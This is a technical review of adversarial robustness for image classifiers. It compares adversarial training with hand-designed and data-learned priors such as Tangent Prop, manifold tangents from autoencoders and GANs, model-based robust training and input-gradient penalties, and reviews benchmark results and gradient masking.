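# Adversarial robustness from priors: hand-designed regularisers compared with priors learned from data

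## Adversarial examples, regularisers and two sources of prior knowledge

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are programs, now usually neural networks, that take in a picture's pixels and return a label such as "frog" or "truck". An ordinary network can correctly label well over 90% of unseen pictures, yet get practically all of them wrong once an attacker has changed the pixel values by amounts that a person barely notices.

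The standard remedy is to train the network on such altered pictures. Another is to train on unaltered pictures but add an assumption about how a good classifier behaves, for instance that its output should not change steeply between very similar pictures. A designer can specify this assumption by hand, or a second model can learn it from data. It is an open question whether a learned assumption can make a network robust without any altered pictures in training.

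Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the term "adversarial example" to around 2014, when a study of deep networks introduced it. The practice goes back to at least 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got past linear spam filters by deliberately changing e-mails. Attacks on spam filters could rewrite the whole message, whereas later researchers try to keep the change as small as possible.

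### Threat models and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The limit belongs to the threat model, the set of changes that the attacker may make. Researchers usually state it as a norm, which measures the size of a change $\delta$, and a maximum size $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\,,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\,.$$

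The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ on it lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$.

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of a digital image. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

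Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and threat model, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Robust accuracy depends on the threat model as well as the network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a large network, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, that has a robust accuracy of 69.78% under $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.5. A network of the same design from the same earlier project, trained against $\ell_2$ changes, reaches 84.97%.

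To find a harmful change, an attacker who knows the model can use the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and the gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise it fastest. The standard iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y\big)\Big).$$

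Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the true label, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's derivative, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the procedure performs gradient ascent, because the attacker wants a high loss.

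### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, Huang and colleagues write the objective, which they credit to Madry and colleagues (2018), as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the worst change within the limit, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. In the common CIFAR-10 recipe, the search takes ten steps of size 2/255 each time an image comes up. One update of the network then requires roughly eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Many recent recipes use a variant, TRADES, whose loss has one term for clean images, another for perturbed ones, and a coefficient that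 sets the balance between them.

Expense and lost clean accuracy are both reasons to look for alternatives. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of matching architecture. For CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attack, the 96 of 98 robust models with a match averaged 7.59 percentage points lower in clean accuracy. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gap was 17.47 points. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches alone, the gaps are 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 and 13.96 for CIFAR-100, so the size of the CIFAR-100 gap is somewhat uncertain.

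### Gradient masking and how evaluators find it

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The RobustBench tutorial demonstrates this on fifty CIFAR-10 images and one adversarially trained network. A plain PGD attack leaves 29 images correctly classified, a stronger version of PGD leaves 27, and a further attack with a different loss brings the number down to 26.

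A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the proportion of images for which a verification program proves that no change within the limit alters the prediction. Accuracy under attack can never fall below certified accuracy. For one network on RobustBench, the two are close, at 32.24% certified and 32.64% under attack. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, which helps to explain why most of the field relies on attacks.

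The common test is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the evaluator. Three of them follow gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's outputs. This mixture guards against gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples exist. For example, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels does not react to a tiny change in a pixel, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. A slightly larger change still pushes pixels over a rounding boundary and can flip the label.

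Several symptoms suggest gradient masking. An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, so it is suspicious when PGD fails but random search or adversarial examples transferred from another network succeed. It is also suspicious when a single gradient step does more damage than many small ones. Evaluators can raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 as a further check, since an attacker can then turn any picture into uniform grey. If a model still appears to beat guessing, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, includes such checks as a screening stage. It sets a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between attacks with and without gradient access, and 0.1 for FOSC, which measures how far an attack has stopped short of a local maximum of the loss.

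Even AutoAttack can miss masking, and RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy that any credible evaluation has found. Some of its corrections concern components that researchers added to a network somebody else had already made robust:

| Added component | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
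| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

MeanSparse removes small deviations from the mean in a trained network's internal features, and a neural ODE block replaces some layers with a differential equation. Each component seemed to add robustness under AutoAttack, but a better evaluation put each network slightly below the one it was built on. For MeanSparse, evaluators replaced the removal step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, they transferred adversarial examples from the original network. The measured robustness of a third defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly because evaluators ran Square Attack thirty times.

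In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to keep such cases rare by restricting which defences they accept. A defence must in general have non-zero input gradients, and it must not use randomness or an optimisation loop when it makes a prediction. They argue that defences that break these conditions often only make gradient attacks harder. The restriction also excludes some methods that use a generative model at test time, regardless of their merit.

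### The best robust accuracies in 2026

In April 2026 the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bunzel gives the record as 75.28%, which is the MeanSparse value before its correction. The 2018 network of Madry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same test. The best CIFAR-100 figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. For ImageNet, at the smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, Croce and colleagues listed 59.68% in May 2026.

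*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is higher than the leader's but is absent from the April table. Wu, Song and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, whereas most earlier leaders were convolutional networks.

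All the leading CIFAR models get their robustness from adversarial training and, in nearly every case, from synthetic images too. The CIFAR-10 leader used 300 million generated images and the CIFAR-100 leader used 50 million. These images come from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the diffusion model needs no additional real photographs because it learns from the same training set as the classifier.

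The effect is large. The best CIFAR-10 entry with neither synthetic nor additional real images has a robust accuracy of about 58%. The entries also differ in network size and training time, so a controlled comparison is more informative. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer with varying proportions of real and generated images. With real images only, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. With nine generated images to every real one, it was 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, which inflates the difference. Still, knowledge that a model has extracted from data already contributes much of the robustness of the strongest systems, which combine it with adversarial training.

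Very few competitive entries used another method. The most notable, a transformer with 53.82% on the ImageNet list, was trained with a penalty on the size of its input gradients on natural images.

These numbers are unlikely to reach 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that work on scaling found that CIFAR-10 robustness grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. No listed model comes near 90%, so that figure must be a projection. The finding implies that a change of 8/255 sometimes alters what the image shows, making the "wrong" answer reasonable in those cases.

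### A regulariser as a prior

A large network can fit its training images in countless ways, and the ways differ in how the network behaves elsewhere. A regulariser is a term added to the training loss that favours some of these solutions over others:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda R(\theta).$$

The function $R$ says which solutions count as bad, and the number $\lambda$ says how much that matters next to fitting the data.

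The oldest example is the squared-weight penalty, $R(w)=\|w\|_2^2$, and it shows why people speak of a prior. In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the parameters before seeing data. The most probable parameters afterwards are those that maximise the likelihood of the data times the prior, or equivalently minimise the sum of their negative logarithms. Suppose the prior holds that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

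$$-\log p(w)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|w\|_2^2+\text{constant}.$$

The usual classification loss is a negative log-likelihood, so adding a squared-weight penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\sigma^2)$ is equivalent to placing a zero-mean Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight. A designer who is confident that the weights are small picks a small $\sigma$, which makes the penalty stronger. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, the $\ell_1$ norm, corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than the Gaussian.

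Many penalties in robustness research correspond only loosely to priors. They constrain the network's behaviour at particular images, for instance its gradient there. A strict prior is a belief held before seeing any data, so it cannot refer to the training images as these penalties do. For them, "prior" means a preference among classifiers that the labels alone do not supply.

### The linear classifier

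For a linear classifier, we can work out exactly how such a preference relates to adversarial training. The two classes have labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and its absolute value is the distance of $w\cdot x+b$ from zero, where the prediction changes.

An attacker adds $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. The margin becomes $m+y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum and has its own limit, so the attacker can treat the pixels separately. The most harmful choice moves every pixel the full distance against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Each term then equals $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the worst margin is

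$$m-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| = m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so if every weight has size 0.01, the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is 30.72. An adversarial perturbation with $\varepsilon=8/255\approx0.0314$ then lowers the margin by about 0.96. If the classifier turns margins into probabilities with the logistic function, this drop can reduce its confidence in the right class from 72% to 50%, although no pixel moves by more than about 3% of its range. The drop is large because there are so many inputs. Random noise of the same size, with an independent sign for each pixel, typically moves the margin by only about 0.017, because most of the small contributions cancel.

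Adversarial training of this classifier needs no search, since the formula gives the answer. With the logistic loss $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ it minimises the sum of $\ell(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)$ over the training images. For small $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$,

$$\ell\big(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\approx \ell(m_i)+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,|\ell'(m_i)| ,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The two methods nearly coincide. They differ in the factor $|\ell'(m_i)|$, the slope of the loss at that image. It is one half for an image on the decision boundary and under 0.01 for one with a margin of 5, so adversarial training eases off once the images are safely classified, while a fixed penalty goes on shrinking the weights.

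The derivation also shows that the right penalty depends on the threat model. A classifier that puts a single weight of 0.554 on one pixel and zero on all the others has the same squared-weight penalty as the classifier above. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, its margin falls by only 0.017, about 55 times less than the margin of the classifier above. The two are equally vulnerable to an $\ell_2$ attack, which reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. A Gaussian prior on the weights is therefore better suited to $\ell_2$ attacks than to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

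### Why the equivalence is only first-order in deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector that applies to every input. Its local counterpart is the input gradient, and the same argument as before gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1 .$$

A penalty on the size of the input gradient thus approximates adversarial training, as long as the gradient at $x$ describes the loss over the whole permitted region. The margin of a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but in a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and the approximation leaves out this curvature. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by only 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, and the omitted second-order term grows with the square of the distance.

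A network can satisfy the penalty by making its loss flat exactly at the training images and leaving it steep a short distance away. PGD might still find the steep region, because it recomputes the gradient after each step, but if the loss is flat enough around the image, the attack has no useful gradient to follow. The regulariser has then caused gradient masking. Robust accuracy for a gradient-regularised network is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluation is strong.

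### Hand-designed and data-derived priors

A hand-designed prior is a preference that a person can state without seeing any training images, such as a preference for small squared weights or small gradients. A data-derived prior is estimated from data, for example by training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from other inputs. One reason to expect data-derived priors to help is the manifold assumption, which Serban and colleagues describe. Under this assumption, nearly all combinations of pixel values are meaningless, and natural images lie on low-dimensional surfaces among them. No designer can write down the shape of those surfaces, but a model trained on many images might learn some of it.

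One can tell the two kinds of prior apart by replacing the dataset and checking whether the preference changes. If X-ray images replace photographs of animals, the squared-weight penalty stays the same, but a discriminator trained on the X-rays would favour quite different patterns from one trained on the animal photographs.

Mixed cases need a sharper version of the test, which asks whether a rule's target for one picture changes when all the other pictures are replaced. Suppose a rule requires the input gradient to be large only where the picture has edges, which a fixed filter finds. The target depends on the data in the sense that it differs from picture to picture, but replacing the other pictures does not change it, so the rule is hand-designed. Another rule might require the gradient to point from the picture towards the average training image of another class. A person also wrote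 this rule, in one line, but replacing the other pictures changes the average and therefore the target. By this test, the prior's content is data-derived, although its form is hand-designed and very little learning is involved.

Every data-derived prior still involves some hand design, since someone decided to use a discriminator and chose its architecture. Tuning $\lambda$ on validation data does not make a hand-designed prior data-derived, because it changes the strength of the preference but not its content. Adversarial training also relies on a hand-designed belief that the label stays constant within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each image. The designer picks the norm and the distance, and using different photographs would not change either.

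### Three readings of "without adversarial examples"

Researchers use the phrase "without adversarial examples" for claims of different strength. The natural-images reading requires the classifier to train only on natural images, apart from the usual crops and mirror images. The random-noise reading also allows added noise, provided that nobody searches for a harmful direction. The linear example shows how much weaker noise is than such a search. The attack-free reading excludes attacks everywhere, including in the training of auxiliary models.

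The attack-free reading divides methods differently from the other two. A classifier can be trained on natural images alone to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, but it still inherits what the teacher learnt from attacks. Such a result is therefore weak evidence on whether a prior learned from data can replace adversarial training. Some implementations of gradient penalties are also borderline, because they estimate the gradient's size by moving the image a tiny distance along the gradient and measuring the change in loss. The moved image differs from a one-step attack only in its purpose.

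Classifiers built on diffusion models pass the attack-free test but fail the natural-images one, because diffusion models train on noisy images. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports on small classifiers that use the internal features of a pretrained diffusion model, with no adversarial training. One version has 88% clean accuracy and 2% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Another, which takes its features from a noisier stage of the diffusion process, has 73% and 39%. Huang and colleagues object that this approach relies heavily on randomness at test time, and that its robust accuracy drops substantially when the attacker averages over the random draws. With the noise fixed, a linear classifier they trained on frozen diffusion features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it needed adversarial training to compete at the usual perturbation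 limits.

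## Known transformations and transformations learned from data

Researchers have used the same regulariser with both kinds of prior. The 1992 version used a list of changes that a designer knew to be harmless, such as small shifts and rotations. In 2011 another group kept the formula but estimated the harmless changes from training images. Both versions predate the work on adversarial examples in deep networks and were designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so any claim about robustness needs a separate argument.

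### Tangent Prop

The designer of a digit reader knows that a "3" moved slightly to the right is still a "3". The obvious way to teach a network this is to add shifted copies to the training set. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1992) objected that the designer must then choose how far to distort the images and how many copies to make. The copies also resemble the originals so closely that each adds little information, which slows training. They instead imposed the invariance directly, as a condition on the network's derivatives.

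Let $s(\alpha,x)$ be the image $x$ after a transformation of size $\alpha$, with $s(0,x)=x$. As $\alpha$ grows from zero, the image traces a curve through the space of possible images. The tangent vector is the direction in which the curve leaves $x$:

$$t(x)=\left.\frac{\partial s(\alpha,x)}{\partial\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0}.$$

It holds one number per pixel, the rate at which that pixel changes as the transformation begins. To approximate it, a program transforms the image by a tiny amount, subtracts the original and divides by the amount. When the network should ignore the transformations, the penalty is

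$$R(\theta)=\sum_x\sum_i\big\|J_f(x)\,t_i(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $i$ runs over the chosen transformations and $J_f(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every network output with respect to every pixel. The product $J_f(x)\,t_i(x)$ is the rate at which the outputs change as transformation $i$ begins.

For example, the six-pixel row (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0) shows a bright, slightly blurred vertical stroke. Shifting it right by a fraction $\alpha$ of a pixel, with linear interpolation, replaces each value $x_j$ by $(1-\alpha)x_j+\alpha x_{j-1}$. The tangent is therefore $t_j=x_{j-1}-x_j$, or (0, −0.2, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0.2) if the space to the left of the row is black. The left side of the stroke darkens and the right side brightens. The output of a linear classifier that returns only the third pixel changes by −0.6 per pixel of shift, so its penalty is (−0.6)² = 0.36. If the classifier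 instead adds the third and fifth pixels, its output changes by −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 and the penalty is zero.

Because the penalty works with derivatives, a network that is locally invariant to several transformations is also locally invariant to their combinations. For example, if its outputs are locally constant under horizontal and vertical shifts, they are also locally constant under diagonal ones. Six tangent vectors, for two translations, rotation, expansion and two kinds of stretching, cover every linear change of an image's coordinates.

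In small experiments, Simard and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 320 handwritten digits, tested them on 160 others, and report that Tangent Prop reduces the amount of training data needed. They measured speed on a toy problem, a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Tangent Prop converged after 1,300 passes through the training set, against 8,000 for training on distorted copies, and each pass took less computation, so it was about ten times faster. They also point out that a designer can make the penalty very strong. With distorted copies, the only comparable control is the size of the distortion, and increasing it soon changes the right answer.

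Since the tangent for one picture does not depend on any other picture, Tangent Prop is a hand-designed prior.

### Tangents from a contractive autoencoder

Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues (2011), in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, did not rely on a designer to list the transformations. They started from the manifold assumption and added that different classes lie on different surfaces, with few images in between. If so, a short step along the surface from one image should lead to another plausible image of the same class, and the classifier's output should not change. The remaining problem is to find the directions that lie along the surface.

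For this they used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $h$ turns an image into a list of features and a decoder $g$ reconstructs the image from them. A contractive autoencoder has an additional penalty on the encoder's Jacobian $J_h$:

$$\sum_x \big\|x-g(h(x))\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\big\|J_h(x)\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty makes the features insensitive to every change of the input. Reconstruction, however, requires the features to differ between a training image and its close neighbours. The cheapest compromise is an encoder that responds to the few directions in which real images vary and ignores the rest.

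A singular value decomposition of $J_h(x)$ recovers those few directions. It produces perpendicular input directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, such that a small step of length $\eta$ along $u_k$ moves the features by about $\eta s_k$. Most of the singular values are tiny. Rifai and colleagues keep the leading directions as estimated tangents and put them into the old penalty in place of the computed shifts and rotations:

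$$\Omega(x)=\sum_k\big\|J_f(x)\,u_k\big\|_2^2 .$$

Training has three stages, none of which searches for harmful changes to the images. First, a stack of contractive autoencoders learns from images without labels. A program then computes and stores the tangents for every training image. Finally, the stack receives an output layer and learns to classify, with the tangent penalty added to the loss. In Rifai and colleagues' version, the first stage also penalises differences between the autoencoder's Jacobian at each image and at a copy with random noise, so that the tangents do not change abruptly between neighbouring points.

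They tested the classifier on unattacked inputs from MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, news stories and maps of forest cover. They report record accuracy on several of these problems among methods that use no domain knowledge. In some cases the classifier also beat convolutional networks and a method that used known transformations.

The learned version can include transformations that change the label, a weakness the hand-designed one avoids. A designer who lists small rotations has already judged that they preserve the label, whereas the autoencoder never sees a label. If its training images include some 4s with an open top and others with a nearly closed top, closing the gap may well be one of its leading directions, but closing it completely turns the "4" into a "9". Rifai and colleagues assume only that labels are insensitive to most of the tangent directions.

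### Tangents from a generative adversarial network

Calculating a decomposition for every training image is slow, and autoencoders of that period reconstructed images rather poorly. Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns short lists of numbers $z$ into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. Despite the name, GANs do not involve adversarial examples. If the generator's images are realistic, they form a surface that approximates the data manifold, and the columns of the generator's Jacobian are tangent to that surface.

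Finding the tangents at a real photograph requires knowing which $z$ produces it, so Kumar and colleagues also trained an encoder $h$ to invert the generator $g$. With early versions of the encoder, the reconstruction often belonged to a different class from the original, so they changed the training objective to make this rarer. In the experiments, they took the ten main tangents from the encoder's Jacobian because it takes less computation than the generator's. They justify this with a short proof that the two Jacobians span the same directions whenever $h(g(z))=z$.

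The proof does not hold in general. Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator outputs $(z,0)$. The encoder $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly from every generated image, but its gradient, $(1,5)$, points mostly away from the line on which those images lie. Some of the supposed tangents may therefore point off the manifold. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the encoder's tangents looked different from the generator's, which were more colourful, though both traced the outlines of objects.

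They evaluated the penalty with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The table gives test error in per cent, so lower is better. The row for all directions shows a penalty that discourages any change in the output under small random noise. Temporal ensembling is a competing method that trains on images altered by known transformations.

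| Method | SVHN, 500 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-based classifier alone | 18.44 | 8.11 | 21.83 | 18.63 |
| With learned tangents | 5.88 | 5.26 | 20.23 | 16.96 |
| With all directions | 10.28 | 4.74 | 20.87 | 16.84 |
| With both penalties | 4.87 | 4.39 | 19.52 | 16.20 |
| Temporal ensembling | 5.12 | 4.42 | – | 12.16 |

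The learned tangents clearly beat the untargeted penalty only on SVHN with 500 labels. Elsewhere the two differ by less than the variation between training runs. Compared with known transformations, the learned ones do about as well on SVHN but are four points worse on CIFAR-10. Kumar and colleagues attribute this gap to their weaker CIFAR-10 encoder and suspect that mirroring also contributes. A designer can specify that mirroring an image leaves its class unchanged, but a tangent can't express this because it describes gradual changes, and an image can't be mirrored gradually.

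### Known and learned models of natural variation

Tangents describe only the beginning of a transformation. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, works with complete transformations, so his approach is closer to the distorted copies that Tangent Prop was meant to replace. The experiments date from *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), a preprint that he wrote with Hassani and Pappas. Their central object is a model of natural variation, a function $G(x,\delta)$ that takes an image and a few numbers $\delta$ and returns the image under different conditions, for instance with more contrast or in snow. The training problem is

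$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

With $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ and a norm limit on $\delta$, this is ordinary adversarial training.

A person can write $G$ in a few lines of code for some changes, such as replacing the black background of a digit with a colour. For others, Robey learns $G$ with MUNIT, an image-translation network. MUNIT takes two unpaired collections of images, such as low-contrast and high-contrast house numbers, and learns to split an image into content, which the collections share, and style, which differs between them. Combining an image's content with a randomly drawn style gives a new version of the image.

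The formula asks for the worst $\delta$, but only some of the training schemes look for it:

- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) searches for the worst case, by gradient ascent on $\delta$.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ random values and keeps the one with the highest loss. This is a weak search for $k=10$ and no search at all for $k=1$.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) trains on all its random draws and never searches.

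In the results below, each classifier was trained on labelled images from one condition and tested on images from another. The figures are percentage accuracies. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Change | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | MRT, 1 draw | MRT, 10 draws | MDA, 5 draws | MAT, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, low to high contrast (learned) | 35.2 | 32.9 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 40.7 |
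| SVHN, day to night (learned) | 33.3 | 30.6 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 63.2 | 19.3 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast (learned) | 67.0 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SVHN, random erasing (known) | 50.3 | 51.9 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 | – |
| SVHN, random erasing (learned) | 57.0 | 54.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 42.0 |

Searching for worst cases mostly did not help. One random draw worked about as well as the worst of ten. Gradient search did much worse on SVHN, though it did best on traffic-sign contrast. Robey suggests that gradient search stays too close to its starting point, and that varied examples are often more useful than difficult ones.

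The comparison behind the large gains in the first rows was uneven, because the learned model had seen unlabelled images from the test condition and the baselines had not. In a fairer experiment on traffic signs with six grades of snow, the baselines and the learned model both had access to only the two mildest grades. On the heaviest snow, the classifiers trained with the learned model still led by nearly 15 points. A learned model can also transfer between datasets. One that had learnt brightness from GTSRB raised accuracy on dark images in another traffic-sign collection from 47.6% to 73.0%.

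Random erasing offers the closest comparison between a known and a learned model. The known model places a black rectangle at a random position, and with one draw per image it improved on ordinary training by 15 points. MUNIT, which was trained on examples of the same change, gained 5 points. Robey inspected its output over a grid of values of $\delta$ and found that it varied hue and background colour but had not learnt to erase anything. He attributes the gain to this accidental variety. MUNIT probably failed to learn erasing because a black rectangle destroys content, whereas the method assumes that only style changes.

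The two gains are not strictly comparable in size, because the test erased part of an image with 50% probability for the known model and 75% for the learned one. Robey calls the second task harder, yet ordinary training scored higher on it. The inspection is firmer evidence, and it shows a risk specific to priors learned from data, that accuracy can rise even when the model has learnt something other than what its designer intended. Robey recommends using a known model where one exists.

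### Perturbations that leave the manifold

None of these results measures robust accuracy under a norm-bounded attack, and there is a geometric reason to expect little of it from tangents alone. Split a small perturbation into a part $\delta_T$ along the tangents and a part $\delta_N$ perpendicular to them. To first order, the output changes by

$$J_f(x)\,\delta=J_f(x)\,\delta_T+J_f(x)\,\delta_N .$$

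The tangent penalty shrinks the first term but does not constrain the second. Ten tangents span only ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so a perturbation in a random direction has, on average, only 0.3% of its squared length within them. An $\ell_2$ attack that follows the input gradient is not random, but once the penalty has succeeded, the gradient has almost no component along the tangents, so the attack also moves almost directly off the estimated manifold.

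In the six-pixel row, Tangent Prop gives a lower penalty to the less robust classifier. The penalty is zero for the classifier that adds the third and fifth pixels and higher for the one that reads only the third. But an attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can move the first classifier's output by $2\varepsilon$ and the second's by only $\varepsilon$. Multiplying both of the first classifier's weights by 100 leaves the penalty at zero but lets the same attacker move its output by $200\varepsilon$.

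Training with $G(x,\delta)$ has the same gap, since the classifier is trained only on changes that the model can produce. Robustness to pixel-level attacks does not reliably carry over to changes such as contrast either. In Robey's contrast test on SVHN, the network with PGD adversarial training scored 32.9%, slightly below the ordinary one. A penalty must also cover directions off the manifold to constrain an attacker who can alter every pixel independently. The all-directions penalty of Kumar and colleagues does this, but it does not distinguish between shifting a digit and adding meaningless speckle.

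## Penalising the size of the input gradient

A penalty that covers every direction can start from the belief that no small change to the input should alter the loss much. A designer can state this belief without looking at any images, and can use the input gradient to write it as a formula.

### From the loss to a penalty

For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the worst first-order increase in the loss is $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the rule for other norms. If the attacker may use any change with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, then

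$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_q\,,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

An $\ell_2$ limit therefore calls for the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient. Adding the right-hand side to the ordinary loss gives the gradient-norm penalty.

Without such a penalty, the gradient tends to be large, especially for large pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in common networks with standard random starting weights, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same change per pixel should raise the loss about seven times as much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to up to 256 pixels a side and found that the growth persisted after training, although strong regularisation eventually removed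 it.

A small gradient is not sufficient for robustness. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a condition that also includes the classifier's margin and the error of the linear approximation. They take as the loss $\ell$ the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that a negative value means a correct answer. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within distance $\varepsilon$. No adversarial example exists within that distance if

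$$\frac{-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_q}\;\ge\;\varepsilon .$$

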